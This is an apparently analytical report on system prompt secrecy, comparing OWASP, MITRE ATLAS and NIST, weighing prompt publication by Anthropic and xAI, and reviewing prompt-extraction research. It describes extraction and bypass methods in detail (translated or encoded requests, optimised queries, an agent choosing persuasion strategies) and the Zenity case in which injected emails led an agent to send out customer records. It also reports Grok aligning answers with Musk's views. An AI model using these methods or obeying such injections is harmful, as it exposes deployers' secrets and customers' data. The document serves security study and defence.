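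ATLAS treats the prompt here as information that an attacker gathers during reconnaissance, before the main attack. Its separate entry on extracting the prompt, AML.T0056, treats the text as property worth stealing. Reconnaissance requires much less information than theft. A rival copying the bank's complaint instructions wants the exact wording, but a fraudster may need only to know that a transfer tool exists and which requests the assistant refuses.

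Meiri reads OWASP's new entry in the same way. Akamai studied more than 170 assistants in real use and found that an assistant may resist a direct request for sensitive information and still reveal what it can do, which tools it has and where it gets its knowledge. Each question that draws this out can look harmless, since ordinary customers also ask what an assistant can do. This makes reconnaissance hard to forbid, because a bank assistant that refused to describe its functions would mostly frustrate ordinary customers.

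### NIST's treatment

NIST covers prompt extraction under "prompt and context stealing" in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. It notes that prompts can be commercial secrets and may take a lot of expertise to develop. It also cites research in which a small set of fixed queries recovered more than 60% of the prompts for some combinations of model and dataset. The same methods can recover retrieved documents, which may matter more than the prompt if they contain customers' data.

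NIST therefore emphasises what the owner loses when the system prompt leaks. Its closest equivalent to OWASP's design rule is about prompt injection. Because current defences don't stop every attack, NIST suggests that designers may assume injection is possible whenever a model reads untrusted input, and limit the damage, for example by giving different models different permissions.

### Where the frameworks agree and differ

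| Framework | How it treats a leaked prompt | Related design advice |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, 2025 | A sign of weaknesses elsewhere in the application | Don't treat the prompt as a secret or a control |
| OWASP, 2026 | An amplifier of other attacks | Assume attackers can discover all hidden context |
| MITRE ATLAS, AML.T0069 | Reconnaissance for a later attack | None in the entry, which describes the technique |
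| NIST, 2025 | A loss of commercial secrets and retrieved data | Assume injection is possible where input is untrusted |

OWASP, MITRE and NIST all accept that users may be able to extract hidden context from a working application. They disagree mainly about why this matters. NIST's concern with commercial secrets gives a company a reason to try to keep the prompt private, while OWASP's 2025 entry gives it little reason to, apart from the passing remark about internal rules. OWASP has since moved closer to MITRE by calling exposure an amplifier. Both now rely on the claim that attacks succeed more often when the attacker knows the configuration, but neither MITRE's entry nor the risk's rank on OWASP's list measures that effect.

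In the 2026 edition, OWASP also assumes that attackers will sometimes get the model to ignore its instructions. Infosecurity Magazine quotes OWASP's advice to build the surrounding system with the expectation that this will happen. In the project's announcement of the new edition, OWASP (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, calls for enforceable controls on what AI systems can access, decide and do.

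The second assumption is enough, without Kerckhoffs's principle, to show that the bank can't rely on the prompt to enforce its transfer limit, because a rule can't protect the money if an attacker can make the model ignore it. The assumption that attackers know the prompt matters for secrets such as the API key, which the bank can move out of the prompt without losing anything.

The fraud alert for transfers of more than $1,500 to a new recipient is a harder case, because it works less well once thieves know the figure. If the model has to apply the rule, OWASP's advice doesn't forbid the bank from putting it in the prompt. But when the bank estimates how much fraud the alert will prevent, it should assume that every thief has read the rule.

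## The case for publishing system prompts

If a company has to assume that attackers know its system prompt, secrecy mainly hides the prompt from ordinary users, journalists and regulators, most of whom will never try to extract it. Supporters of publication argue that these people have an interest in reading the instructions that shape the answers they get.

Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, surveyed 109 people and found that they overwhelmingly wanted transparency about system prompts. Participants particularly wanted prompts to protect privacy and avoid bias. Most of them might never read a published prompt, but publication can still inform them if a few people read it closely and tell others what they find.

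### The argument from accountability

An employee can change what a chatbot tells its users by adding a sentence to the system prompt, which takes minutes, while training the model to behave differently often takes weeks or months. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts the development of AI, argues in *Make The Prompt Public* that this makes the prompt the easiest place for a rogue employee or an impulsive chief executive to introduce a political bias. The group also worries about hidden advertising, such as a chatbot that recommends a particular brand of antidepressant to users who say they feel sad.

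Users can't easily tell from a chatbot's answers whether the system prompt is responsible for them. In 2024, for example, Google's Gemini image generator added black and brown people to pictures of Vikings and Nazi soldiers. The AI Futures Project attributes this to a line about representing all groups equally, in a prompt that also instructed the model not to reveal the guidelines. President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) seems to describe the same incident but attributes it to the model's training. Publishing the prompt would have made it easier to check which explanation was right.

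### What Anthropic publishes

Anthropic began publishing the system prompts for its Claude chat apps in August 2024 and promised to keep them up to date (Willison, 2024). It was still publishing them in September 2026, when it added the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1. It also keeps older versions online, so readers can see what has changed.

For example, Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a long new section on copyright in the Fable 5.1 prompt. Anthropic added it within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company, and Willison doubts that this was a coincidence. Anthropic also removed instructions not to encourage people to keep talking to Claude. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, suggests that the old rules may have made conversations end too abruptly or, less charitably,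 reduced use of the product. Anthropic gives no reason in the prompt, which still instructs Claude not to ask users to stay once they want to leave.

Another published passage covers Anthropic's suspension of access to two of its models in June 2026 to comply with US export controls. The passage, which Willison (2026) quoted in August, tells Claude to confirm the suspension if asked and to describe the controls fairly without offering an opinion. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this subject, and publication lets readers see that it didn't tell Claude to take its side.

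However, the published text is incomplete. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the core prompt for each current model, which it uses in some chats with web search off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions for other chats, including those with web search on. Its updates to these prompts also don't apply to the API, which developers use to build their own products on Claude.

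Tool descriptions are still missing too. Willison had to rely on a leak to read them for *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (May 2025). In September 2026, he asked Fable 5.1 about a tool for ending conversations that the published prompt no longer mentioned. The model described detailed rules for using it and attributed them to a separate block that the app adds after the core prompt. It also listed blocks for memory, web search and file creation. A model can be wrong about its own prompt, but this account fits Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. Willison also notes that Anthropic doesn't publish the prompts for Claude Code and Claude Cowork, its tools for programming and office work.

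Some of the missing text matters to users. Breunig used an extracted copy of the Fable 5.1 prompt, which includes rules on which personal details Claude may store. The rules treat salaries and savings balances as sensitive but allow Claude to store rent and mortgage payments. Anthropic publishes the rules about bullet points, but people who care about privacy would probably be more interested in reading the storage rules.

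### What xAI publishes

xAI started publishing the system prompts of its Grok chatbot after someone changed the prompt Grok used on X. After the change, on May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with claims about "white genocide" in South Africa. According to Neowin, xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its code review, but didn't name the person responsible. The company promised stricter controls and put Grok's prompts on GitHub. Neowin called publishing them a first for a leading AI company, though Anthropic had been publishing prompts for nine months.

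xAI's collection was in some ways broader than Anthropic's. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) lists prompts for Grok's website, for its bot on X and for a feature that explains posts, as well as text that xAI adds to requests through its API. The institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or three Chinese developers.

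The collection soon proved useful. In July 2025, xAI admitted that when users asked Grok 4 what it thought, the model sometimes searched for the views of xAI or Musk and aligned its answers with them. Willison (2025) reported that the company changed the prompt and posted the edit on GitHub. The new prompt instructed Grok to base its answers on its own analysis, not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Neumann and colleagues used the same public history to trace several edits made within a week. On July 9, xAI deleted an instruction that encouraged politically incorrect claims if Grok could substantiate them, and on July 12 it added a similar one.

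But Willison found a serious gap in the published history. Grok had posted antisemitic material that month, and xAI partly blamed a prompt that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". That text had never appeared in the history. xAI was updating the collection by hand, and Willison urged the company to automate the updates.

By September 2026, xAI's collection of Grok prompts looked abandoned. The company last updated it on November 18, 2025, according to its GitHub page, although it updated other projects as recently as September 10, 2026. *System Prompts Leaks*, a public collection of extracted prompts, has text for the newer Grok 4.2. Anyone who wants to know what xAI currently tells Grok probably has to rely on extracted prompts again.

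### What governments ask for

The executive order of July 2025 applies only to LLMs that US federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order tells the White House budget office to let vendors meet this transparency requirement by disclosing "the LLM's system prompt, specifications, evaluations, or other relevant documentation". A vendor can therefore comply without disclosing its system prompt.

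The budget office's guidance asks for even less by default. Its director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, tells agencies to request four things from every vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a summary document about the model, system or data
- resources that help people use the product
- a way for users to report biased output

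The system prompt is not on this list, but it is among the further information an agency may request if it needs more assurance, particularly about how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An agency may also ask a vendor that resells another company's model to disclose any system prompt the vendor has added.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions for its own contracts in May. The guidance and the instructions concern disclosure to the agency that buys the model, so a vendor can comply without disclosing anything to the public.

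The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI addresses system prompts more directly, but it doesn't require companies to publish them either. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to give the EU's AI Office a report, which must include the system prompt, on each model that poses systemic risk. This category includes models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The code is voluntary, though companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the code, xAI has signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has declined.

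The EU GPAI Code of Practice refers to "the system prompt" as though each model had only one. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, argues that signatories should submit the prompts for all their own products that use the model. Otherwise the AI Office might miss a relevant safeguard, such as an instruction about political questions that xAI included in Grok 4's chat prompt but not in its API prompt. Chan thinks the code probably doesn't cover prompts that other companies write, so a bank that built an assistant on one of these models wouldn't have to submit its prompt.

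### An accurate copy for attackers

Publishing a system prompt saves attackers the work of extracting it and the doubt about whether the model invented part of the text. ITPro reported warnings about this when Anthropic began publishing its prompts, but concluded that the decision had not significantly increased the threat. Experiments are needed to measure the size of the effect.

Companies can reduce the risk by publishing a rule without the details that would help someone break it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (2026) forbids Claude to explain coded terms people use to trade child abuse material, but doesn't list the terms. It also names the warnings Anthropic may send to the model when separate software flags a conversation. An attacker can learn from this that a cybersecurity warning exists, but not exactly what triggers it.

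The AI Futures Project would let companies black out dangerous passages if they explain why and have outside experts check what they removed. The same approach would work for the bank's fraud alert for transfers of more than $1,500 to a new recipient. The bank could say that it monitors transfers for fraud and show the threshold only to an auditor.

### Whether the published prompt is the real one

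A company could publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project replies that companies could lie about car emissions or calorie counts too, and that most don't because regulators, investors and journalists punish explicit lies. It also wants legal protection for whistleblowers, who would know about a secret second prompt.

This is a reasonable answer to deliberate fraud, but xAI's record suggests that public copies can also go out of date for more ordinary reasons. A company that updates its public copy by hand can forget or lose interest. An employee who bypasses code review to change the live prompt is also unlikely to update the public version. The AI Futures Project claims that nobody could secretly bias a model whose prompt is public, but this is true only if the public copy updates automatically whenever the live prompt changes.

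Chan suggests that the AI Office compare the prompts it receives with those that outsiders have extracted, but cautions that extractions can be unreliable. The office could also ask companies how they prevent unauthorised changes. Companies that make their models better at resisting extraction also make it harder for outsiders to confirm that the published prompt is genuine.

### Chatbots and banks

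The accountability argument is strongest for general chatbots, which many people consult about politics, health and the news. A bank's assistant answers narrower questions, and the bank has commercial reasons to keep its prompt private. The prompt may also describe internal procedures that customers have little reason to read.

Still, customers would want to know if the prompt told the assistant to recommend the bank's own credit card to people who ask about debt. The bank could publish its rules on recommendations, refusals and personal data, and keep its complaint-handling instructions private. It could also show the whole prompt to a regulator in confidence, much as the EU code asks of model developers. The regulator could then check the prompt without competitors seeing it, though customers would have to trust the regulator to notice problems.

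### Published prompts as evidence about safety

A published prompt shows what a company asked its model to do, so outsiders can test whether the model does it. Willison tried an example from the Fable 5.1 prompt in which a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog. Claude declined to draw Sonic and offered a skateboarding axolotl instead, in almost the same words as the example. One success with the prompt's own example is little evidence of how well the rule works when users word their requests differently.

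The prompt can also be a safety measure. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, it found that they handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models did and needed improvement in some areas of child safety. Anthropic says it largely dealt with these problems by updating the prompt for its chat apps. Since those updates don't apply to the API, developers who build on the same models may need to write similar instructions themselves, and they can use the published prompt as a starting point.

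Changes to a prompt are harder to interpret. When a company deletes a rule, it may have abandoned the policy, or it may have trained the model to follow the rule without a reminder. Training can also introduce biases that never appear in the prompt. The AI Futures Project therefore wants companies to publish specifications like OpenAI's Model Spec as well as their prompts. OpenAI had not published its chat prompts when the Future of Life Institute checked in late 2025.

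Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of companies that publish their prompts and companies that don't. The Future of Life Institute's 2026 safety grades are not a substitute for one. Anthropic came first with a C+, but xAI got an F despite having published prompts, and OpenAI came second. Prompt transparency is one of the 37 indicators behind the grades, so publishing prompts may itself raise a company's score slightly. The companies also differ in their models, their users and how hard attackers try to break their products, and any of these differences could matter more than whether the prompt is public.

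## Can a system prompt be kept from users?

A company's choice to publish or hide its prompt matters less if users can get the text anyway. In February 2023, shortly after Microsoft released its Bing Chat search assistant, the user Kevin Liu got it to print its instructions. According to the extract that Willison (2023) posted, they included the assistant's internal name, Sydney, and a directive to refuse requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Microsoft confirmed within a week that the text was genuine, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database.

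People who extract a prompt rarely get confirmation that it is accurate, so they can't be sure that the model didn't make the text up. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, tested 11 models on known prompts so that they could check the results. They wrote five requests for the prompt and had GPT-4 paraphrase them into 100 more. An extraction counted as exact if it contained every sentence of the prompt, and as approximate if it contained at least 90% of the prompt's tokens in the right order. On GPT-4, exact extraction succeeded for 63% of the prompts and approximate extraction for 86%. Even on Alpaca-7B, the most resistant model, approximate extraction succeeded for 68%. Sending all 105 requests to GPT-4 cost less than a dollar per prompt.

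These prompts were easy to extract, however, because most were short, many were ordinary user requests (one asked for a haiku), and none told the model to keep them private. Commercial prompts have since become much longer, and companies now train models not to reveal them.

### What counts as recovery

Researchers disagree about what a successful extraction is. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a strict definition, in which the attacker looks for a query AQ such that

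P(R = S | AQ) = 1

where S is the system prompt and R is the model's reply. The model must be certain to answer with the exact prompt and nothing else. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) also counts partial instructions, and fragments from which someone could reconstruct protected text. If a model leaks two sentences out of fifty, the attacker has failed by the strict definition and succeeded by the loose one.

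It helps to separate three results that studies often group together.

| Result | What the attacker has | Example from the bank assistant | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recovery | The text itself | The complaint instructions, word for word | Compare it with the original text |
| Recovery in substance | The model's paraphrase or summary | "I can't discuss other customers, and there is a daily limit" | Compare the rules one by one |
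| Inference from behaviour | A guess based on the assistant's answers | The assistant always declines a certain kind of question | Predict its answers to new questions |

Automatic scores can rate a false copy of a system prompt above a correct paraphrase. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read the user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A false copy that tells the agent to refuse these tasks scored 84% on ROUGE-L, a measure of shared word sequences, while a correct paraphrase in a different format scored 27%.

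Many studies therefore use cosine similarity. Software converts each text into an embedding and measures the angle between the two embeddings. Texts with similar meanings usually score close to 1, even if they share few words. However, texts on the same subject can also score highly when they differ in details that the attacker may want.

### Getting the model to write it out

The simplest way to extract a system prompt is to ask for it, perhaps while claiming to be a developer or telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions. This works when the model treats the request like any other request to repeat part of its input. Developers can tell the model to refuse, or they can add software that blocks replies containing the prompt.

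An attacker can ask for the system prompt in another form, such as a translation, an encoding or a data file. Models learn from examples which requests to refuse, and a formatting task may not look much like those examples. A filter that searches for the prompt's English sentences won't find them in a Japanese translation. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito got Bing Chat's prompt by asking for it in Japanese and translating the reply, after the same request in English had failed.

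Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito tested a filter that blocked any reply sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt. To get around it, they asked the models to disguise their replies, for instance by putting a symbol between words. They still extracted 68% to 80% of prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, depending on the dataset, but almost none from the much smaller Alpaca-7B. The method works better on more capable models because they are better at following the formatting instructions.

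Attackers can also have a program search for a query that works. Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *PLeak*, ran this search on a practice model of their own, using a collection of practice prompts. The program tries to find a query q that minimises

L(q) = − Σ (1/n) log P(s | s, q)

where the sum runs over the practice prompts s, n is the number of tokens in s, and P(s | s, q) is the probability that the practice model, given s followed by q, replies by repeating s. A lower value of L means that the query makes the model more likely to recite its prompt. The program uses the practice model's gradients to estimate which changes to the query's tokens will help. It starts by trying to recover only the first few tokens of each prompt and gradually extends the target, because a model that has started reciting a text tends to continue.

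The attacker then sends several of the finished queries to the real application and keeps the text that the replies have in common. The attacker does not need access to the application's model, provided that queries tuned on one model also work on another. Hui and colleagues exactly reconstructed the prompts of 68% of 50 applications on Poe, a chatbot platform, compared with 20% using handwritten queries from earlier studies.

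### Reconstructing it from ordinary answers

An attacker can also reconstruct a prompt without asking for it. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a small model, output2prompt, to guess a prompt from the answers it produces. They asked each application to describe itself, suggest questions and uses, and compare itself with ChatGPT. A normal customer might ask for the same things, so a filter for suspicious requests has little to detect.

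This can work because prompts affect what a model writes. *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) estimated that the prompt accounted for 24.4% of the variation in models' outputs on average. The figure was 43% for maths problems, where prompts can change how a model explains its reasoning, and 2% for multiple-choice questions with standard answers.

The reconstructions are paraphrases. On 29 real prompts from OpenAI's GPT Store, output2prompt reached a cosine similarity of 0.90, but only 6.4 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures shared phrases. Long prompts also come out shorter. When the originals averaged 433 tokens, the reconstructions averaged 204, but the cosine similarity was still 0.97. Because cosine similarity can stay this high when about half the length is lost, it can't show whether a reconstruction includes a particular rule.

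The reconstruction won't include rules that never affect the answers. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov give the example of a prompt that makes the model act as a historian until the user types a certain keyword, and as a technology forecaster afterwards. Their method would recover only the historian role. For the same reason, it would probably miss the bank's silent fraud alert.

### An agent that chooses its next strategy

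In these methods, the attacker mostly decides in advance what to send. In *Just Ask* (January 2026, revised June 2026), Zheng, Wu and colleagues instead gave a coding agent a set of strategies and let it choose the next one based on how the target had responded. The study reported 100% success against 41 commercial models.

The agent, JustAsk, has 28 strategies. Fourteen are single messages that either change the form of the request (for example through role-play, translation or structured output) or try to persuade the model with claims of authority, flattery or an invitation to reflect on itself. The other 14 are plans for longer conversations, such as building up from small requests to large ones, or getting help with unrelated tasks before returning to the system prompt. The researchers wrote the strategies, so the agent learns only which ones to use.

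It chooses the strategy s with the highest upper confidence bound, a standard way to balance what has worked against what is still uncertain:

UCB(s) = r + c√(ln N / n)

where r is the strategy's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has tried it, N is the total number of attempts, and c is a constant, here √2. The second term is a bonus for strategies the agent has rarely tried. Suppose that after ten attempts, one strategy has succeeded in three of six tries and another has failed in its only try. The first scores 0.5 + 0.88 = 1.38 and the second scores 0 + 2.15 = 2.15, so the agent gives the second another chance.

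The formula may have mattered less than its prominence in the paper suggests. An untried strategy normally gets an unlimited bonus, so an agent that followed the formula strictly would try all 28 strategies before repeating any. JustAsk had only 20 attempts per model, and it usually needed one strategy. For 33 of the 41 models, a single message asking the model to reflect on itself and its guidelines was enough. The other eight required longer conversations, and GPT-5.2-codex took 11 turns.

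In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4 with a known prompt, the agent's choice of strategies did help. The agent reached a similarity of 0.87 to the real prompt within five attempts, while choosing strategies at random took ten. But a plain request without any strategy scored 0.80, which beat the full agent's 0.76 when only three attempts were allowed.

### What the 100% measures

Zheng and colleagues didn't have the real prompts for most of the 41 models, so they measured whether each model's answers agreed with each other. Their consistency score is

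½ [sim(a₁, a₂) + sim(a, b)]

where sim is cosine similarity, a₁ and a₂ are replies to the same strategy used twice, and a and b are replies to different strategies. A score of 0.7 or more counted as success. All 41 models passed, but only 30 would have passed at 0.80, and 19 at 0.85.

Agreement is some evidence of accuracy, because a model that invents a prompt may invent a different one each time. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had used the same idea, but they trained their check on 16,000 extractions from known prompts, so it could learn how much agreement indicated a correct copy. For most models, its confident judgments were right more than 90% of the time. JustAsk had no comparable calibration for its threshold, and it acknowledges that its score measures agreement rather than accuracy.

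A model can describe itself consistently without quoting a prompt, because it learned in training how it should behave. In the paper's worked example, one reply mentions being helpful, harmless and honest, and declining harmful requests. Another mentions helpfulness, safety and truthfulness, and refusing to assist with illegal activities. Their similarity score is 0.891, which the paper treats as a successful extraction with high confidence. But almost any modern assistant might give either answer, whatever its prompt contained.

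Zheng and colleagues classed 68% of the extractions as weak descriptions, containing a basic identity and general guidelines, and 29% as strong descriptions with specific rules. The extraction was verbatim for only one of the 41 models (2%), xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast.

The threshold for success is low. Step3, a model from the Chinese company StepFun, counted as a success with a consistency score of 0.77, even though it claimed that its developer was StepFun, DeepSeek or OpenAI depending on the strategy. Eleven models named the wrong developer at least once. The paper's explanation, that these models had learned from other companies' outputs in training, is plausible. It also suggests that some of the supposed prompt text came from training.

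Many of the models may have had no hidden prompt to find. JustAsk reached them through OpenRouter, which passes requests to different companies' models. These requests often contain only what the developer supplies, without the system prompt from the company's own chat app. Claude Opus 4.5 at first denied having a document it could quote, which may have been true. JustAsk kept asking until the model described some principles, and the researchers counted these as a successful extraction.

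Some providers, including xAI, add text of their own, which may help explain why the only verbatim extraction came from Grok.

The researchers could have helped settle the matter with a simple control, either by comparing each extraction with an unrelated assistant's prompt or by running JustAsk on a model with no system prompt to see what it "recovered". Other studies have used such controls. *PromptKeeper* (2024) uses a model without a prompt as its benchmark for zero leakage. Chen and colleagues compare suspected copies with an unrelated prompt from the same field, because answers to the same question resemble each other even when the prompts differ.

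Li and colleagues' results suggest that the baseline could be high. In their tests on agents, many extractions contained none of the structural keywords they had picked from the real prompt, such as its domain concepts and behavioural constraints, but still scored between 53% and 74% on sentence similarity. The two studies used different similarity measures, so we can't infer from these figures what an unrelated prompt would have scored in JustAsk's tests. But they are a good reason not to read a score of 0.7 as meaning that 70% of the prompt was recovered.

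### Checks against known prompts

Zheng and colleagues did compare some extractions with real text. Their copy of Grok's prompt had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published. That is about the same as the score for the two generic descriptions in their worked example, but the copy is more convincing because it included the prompt's policy tags, its principle of "maximal truthfulness" and specific information about xAI's products. This is good evidence that JustAsk can recover a real prompt, although Grok didn't resist, and xAI's published prompts might have been in its training data.

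The researchers also found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the real prompt as conversations went on. This strongly supports using consistency as a guide to accuracy when there is a prompt to recover. However, two measures can rise together while one stays well below the other. The result also doesn't extend to models with no hidden prompt, whose answers can be consistent without being accurate about anything.

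Zheng and colleagues built at least some of the prompts in their controlled tests from self-descriptions extracted earlier from the same models. A model that ignored its prompt and produced its usual self-description could therefore still have scored well. This problem affects their defence experiment in particular, and possibly the correlation too.

The test on five production assistants is more informative because these products have substantial prompts. The table shows how closely the reference prompt matches the prompts extracted with JustAsk and with Raccoon, a set of handwritten requests from an earlier benchmark.

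| Assistant | JustAsk | Raccoon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI | 0.872 | 0.919 |
| Codex CLI | 0.671 | 0.589 |
| Cursor Agent CLI | 0.621 | 0.618 |
| Perplexity Sonar | 0.680 | 0.450 |
| Copilot CLI | 0.669 | 0.455 |
| Average | 0.703 | 0.606 |

JustAsk did better on average, and adding Raccoon's requests to its strategies raised its average to 0.724. But four of the five assistants scored below 0.7 for accuracy, which was the threshold for success on consistency. Only Gemini CLI and Codex CLI have public source code that reveals the real prompt. The reference texts for the other three presumably came from earlier extractions, so those assistants' scores are less certain.

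The best evidence on ordinary applications comes from a less sophisticated attack. Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications*, tested 200 applications on each of six platforms, including the GPT Store, Poe and Alibaba's agent platform. They collected attack queries from public sources and sent each one ten times. Where possible, they asked the developer to confirm a leak. Otherwise, they counted content as leaked only if it appeared in at least seven of the ten replies and two researchers agreed that it was a leak.

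By this standard, 1,064 of the 1,200 applications leaked, with rates between 81% and 93.5% on the six platforms. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* cites a similar 2025 finding that 92.2% of 14,904 custom GPTs were vulnerable.

Yang and colleagues also relied partly on agreement between replies, and they counted partial prompts as leaks. But developers had written each application's prompt for a particular product, so a generic self-description would have been easier to spot. The leaked text always included the application's main task and rules. It sometimes also included developers' phone numbers or home addresses, which a model is unlikely to invent the same way seven times.

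About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Yang and colleagues don't report how many of the 136 applications that didn't leak had one, but even if all of them did, the leak rate among applications with the instruction would be about 80%.

### Learning the rules without the text

Someone who wants to know how an application behaves may not need its prompt. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a substitute model that imitates the decisions of a service's guardrail, without seeing the guardrail's rules. Their program sends requests, records how the guardrail responds, and concentrates on cases where the substitute's decision differs from the guardrail's. It then alters and combines these requests to produce new ones.

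Output formats can also reveal parts of a system prompt. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, the system prompt required a warehouse assistant to answer in a fixed report format, with fields for the product, stock level, action and reasoning. When the attacker tried to get the assistant to continue its own prompt, it replied that it didn't have the information, but it used the report format and so revealed every field. The reply scored 83% on similarity to the real prompt, even though it contained none of the rules about when to reorder stock.

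Inferring a system prompt's rules from the assistant's answers can be more useful to an attacker than having a copy of the prompt. A bank's prompt might tell the assistant never to discuss other customers, but a copy won't show whether the assistant always obeys. A user can test this by asking about other customers in twenty different ways, and may also discover restrictions that come from the model's training or from separate software.

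This method works less well for rules that rarely apply, and it may never reveal a silent one such as the bank's fraud alert. To learn such a rule, an attacker would probably need its text or at least a detailed paraphrase.

### Short prompts, long prompts and exact text

A determined user can probably get most of a short prompt, often nearly word for word. The prompts in Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's main experiments were short, and so was the Claude 3 Sonnet prompt they extracted from a live service in March 2024. They checked their copy against the prompt an Anthropic employee had posted on Twitter. It lacked three of the posted sentences and had one extra, but was otherwise very close. Extractions through several languages had the same differences, so Anthropic may have edited the prompt in the meantime.

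The evidence on long prompts is more mixed. In one test by Zheng and colleagues, which used a known prompt of 1,168 tokens, Raccoon's handwritten requests reached a similarity of 0.95 on DeepSeek V3 but only 0.70 on GPT-4o. Li and colleagues also found that older attacks weaken on long, structured prompts. Long prompts do still leak, and Li and colleagues took many of their longest test prompts from public collections of leaked ones. These collections contain only successful extractions, so they can't be used to estimate how often extraction fails.

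An attacker can probably recover the main instructions of most long prompts but may not know which details are missing or wrong. This uncertainty matters less if the attacker can test the recovered rules on the application.

Exact text matters most for secrets such as the bank's API key, where one wrong character makes a copy useless. Results conflict on how easily such secrets can be extracted. Zheng and colleagues first put fake keys in their controlled prompts, but dropped them partly because they "proved impractical to extract". The models may have guarded anything that looked like a password more carefully than their general guidelines. However, the attacking agent in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* extracted secrets from most of the models it targeted.

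Yang and colleagues found real credentials and other access details in 1.6% of the leaked prompts, or about 17 applications. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put the key for a mapping service in the prompt.

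## How tool schemas and agent configuration become known

A simple chatbot has little hidden text beyond its system prompt, and everything it writes goes to the user. An agent has more hidden text because its developers have to describe every tool it can call, and they often add rules for using the tools, a list of data sources, and separate prompts for subagents, which are helper agents that each handle part of a task.

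An agent's configuration text can also be exposed through channels other than its replies to the user. The agent sends messages to its tools, and some of those tools belong to other companies. Many agents also run on the user's own computer and keep their settings in files there.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can reveal | Could training the model to refuse close it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the agent | Any user, or an outsider whose messages it reads | Tools, data sources and rules | Partly, but users have good reasons to ask |
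| Unpacking the software | Anyone who can download it | Prompts and schemas inside the program | No |
| Adding a tool to one's own copy | Any user who can connect tools | The agent's prompt and built-in tools | Partly, if the training covers tool calls |
| Publishing a tool that others install | The tool's author | Each victim's messages and list of tools | Only partly, because honest tools need some of this text |
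| Opening settings files and dashboards | Anyone with access to them | Prompts, tools and often passwords | No |

### What a schema adds to the rules

Suppose the bank assistant's prompt says that unusual transfers need approval from staff. Someone who reads this learns that the bank has an approval process. The schema for the transfer tool might tell them more:

```
transfer_funds
  source_account       text, required
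  destination_account  text, required
  amount               number, required
  staff_approval_id    text, optional
```

They now know the function's exact name, that approval is given as an ID, and that the model fills in this ID itself. This is a serious weakness if the payment software accepts any ID, but harmless if the software checks each ID against the bank's records.

Exact names matter because software usually rejects a call with a wrong name. They are also easy to pass on. A loose summary of this schema is nearly as useful as the original if it includes the five exact names, whereas a paraphrase of the bank's complaint instructions loses the wording that took months to write.

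A list of tools also shows which other systems an agent can reach. MITRE's *Tool Definitions* gives as examples company files in OneDrive or SharePoint and an email tool that an attacker could use to send data out. Attackers can use the list to decide which agents are worth attacking.

Knowing a tool's schema doesn't give anyone permission to use the tool, however. An attacker who knows about `transfer_funds` still has to get the assistant to call it, or find a password that the payment service accepts.

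### Asking the agent what it can do

The easiest way to learn about an agent's tools is to ask. MITRE's *Discover AI Agent Configuration*, entry AML.T0084 in the ATLAS catalogue, lists this alongside opening the agent's dashboard or configuration files. Besides tools, its sub-entries cover three things an attacker may look for:

- the data sources an agent can use, which may hold customer data or internal policies (*Embedded Knowledge*)
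- the events that start it working, such as an incoming email (*Activation Triggers*)
- paths in its software that lead from a user's or model's text to a function that runs code (*Call Chains*)

The events that trigger an agent matter because an outsider may be able to cause them. If an agent reads every email that arrives in an inbox, anyone who knows the address can send it questions without having an account.

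The security company Zenity demonstrated this in June 2025, in an exercise that MITRE lists as a case study. Zenity used Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build a customer-service agent modelled on one at the consultancy McKinsey. The agent read customers' emails, looked up their past dealings with the firm and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant. The researchers used prompt injections to find out the agent's data sources and tools. They then wrote another injection that made the agent retrieve private customer records and send them out with its email tool. Microsoft has since blocked the prompts they used, though MITRE warns that others may still work.

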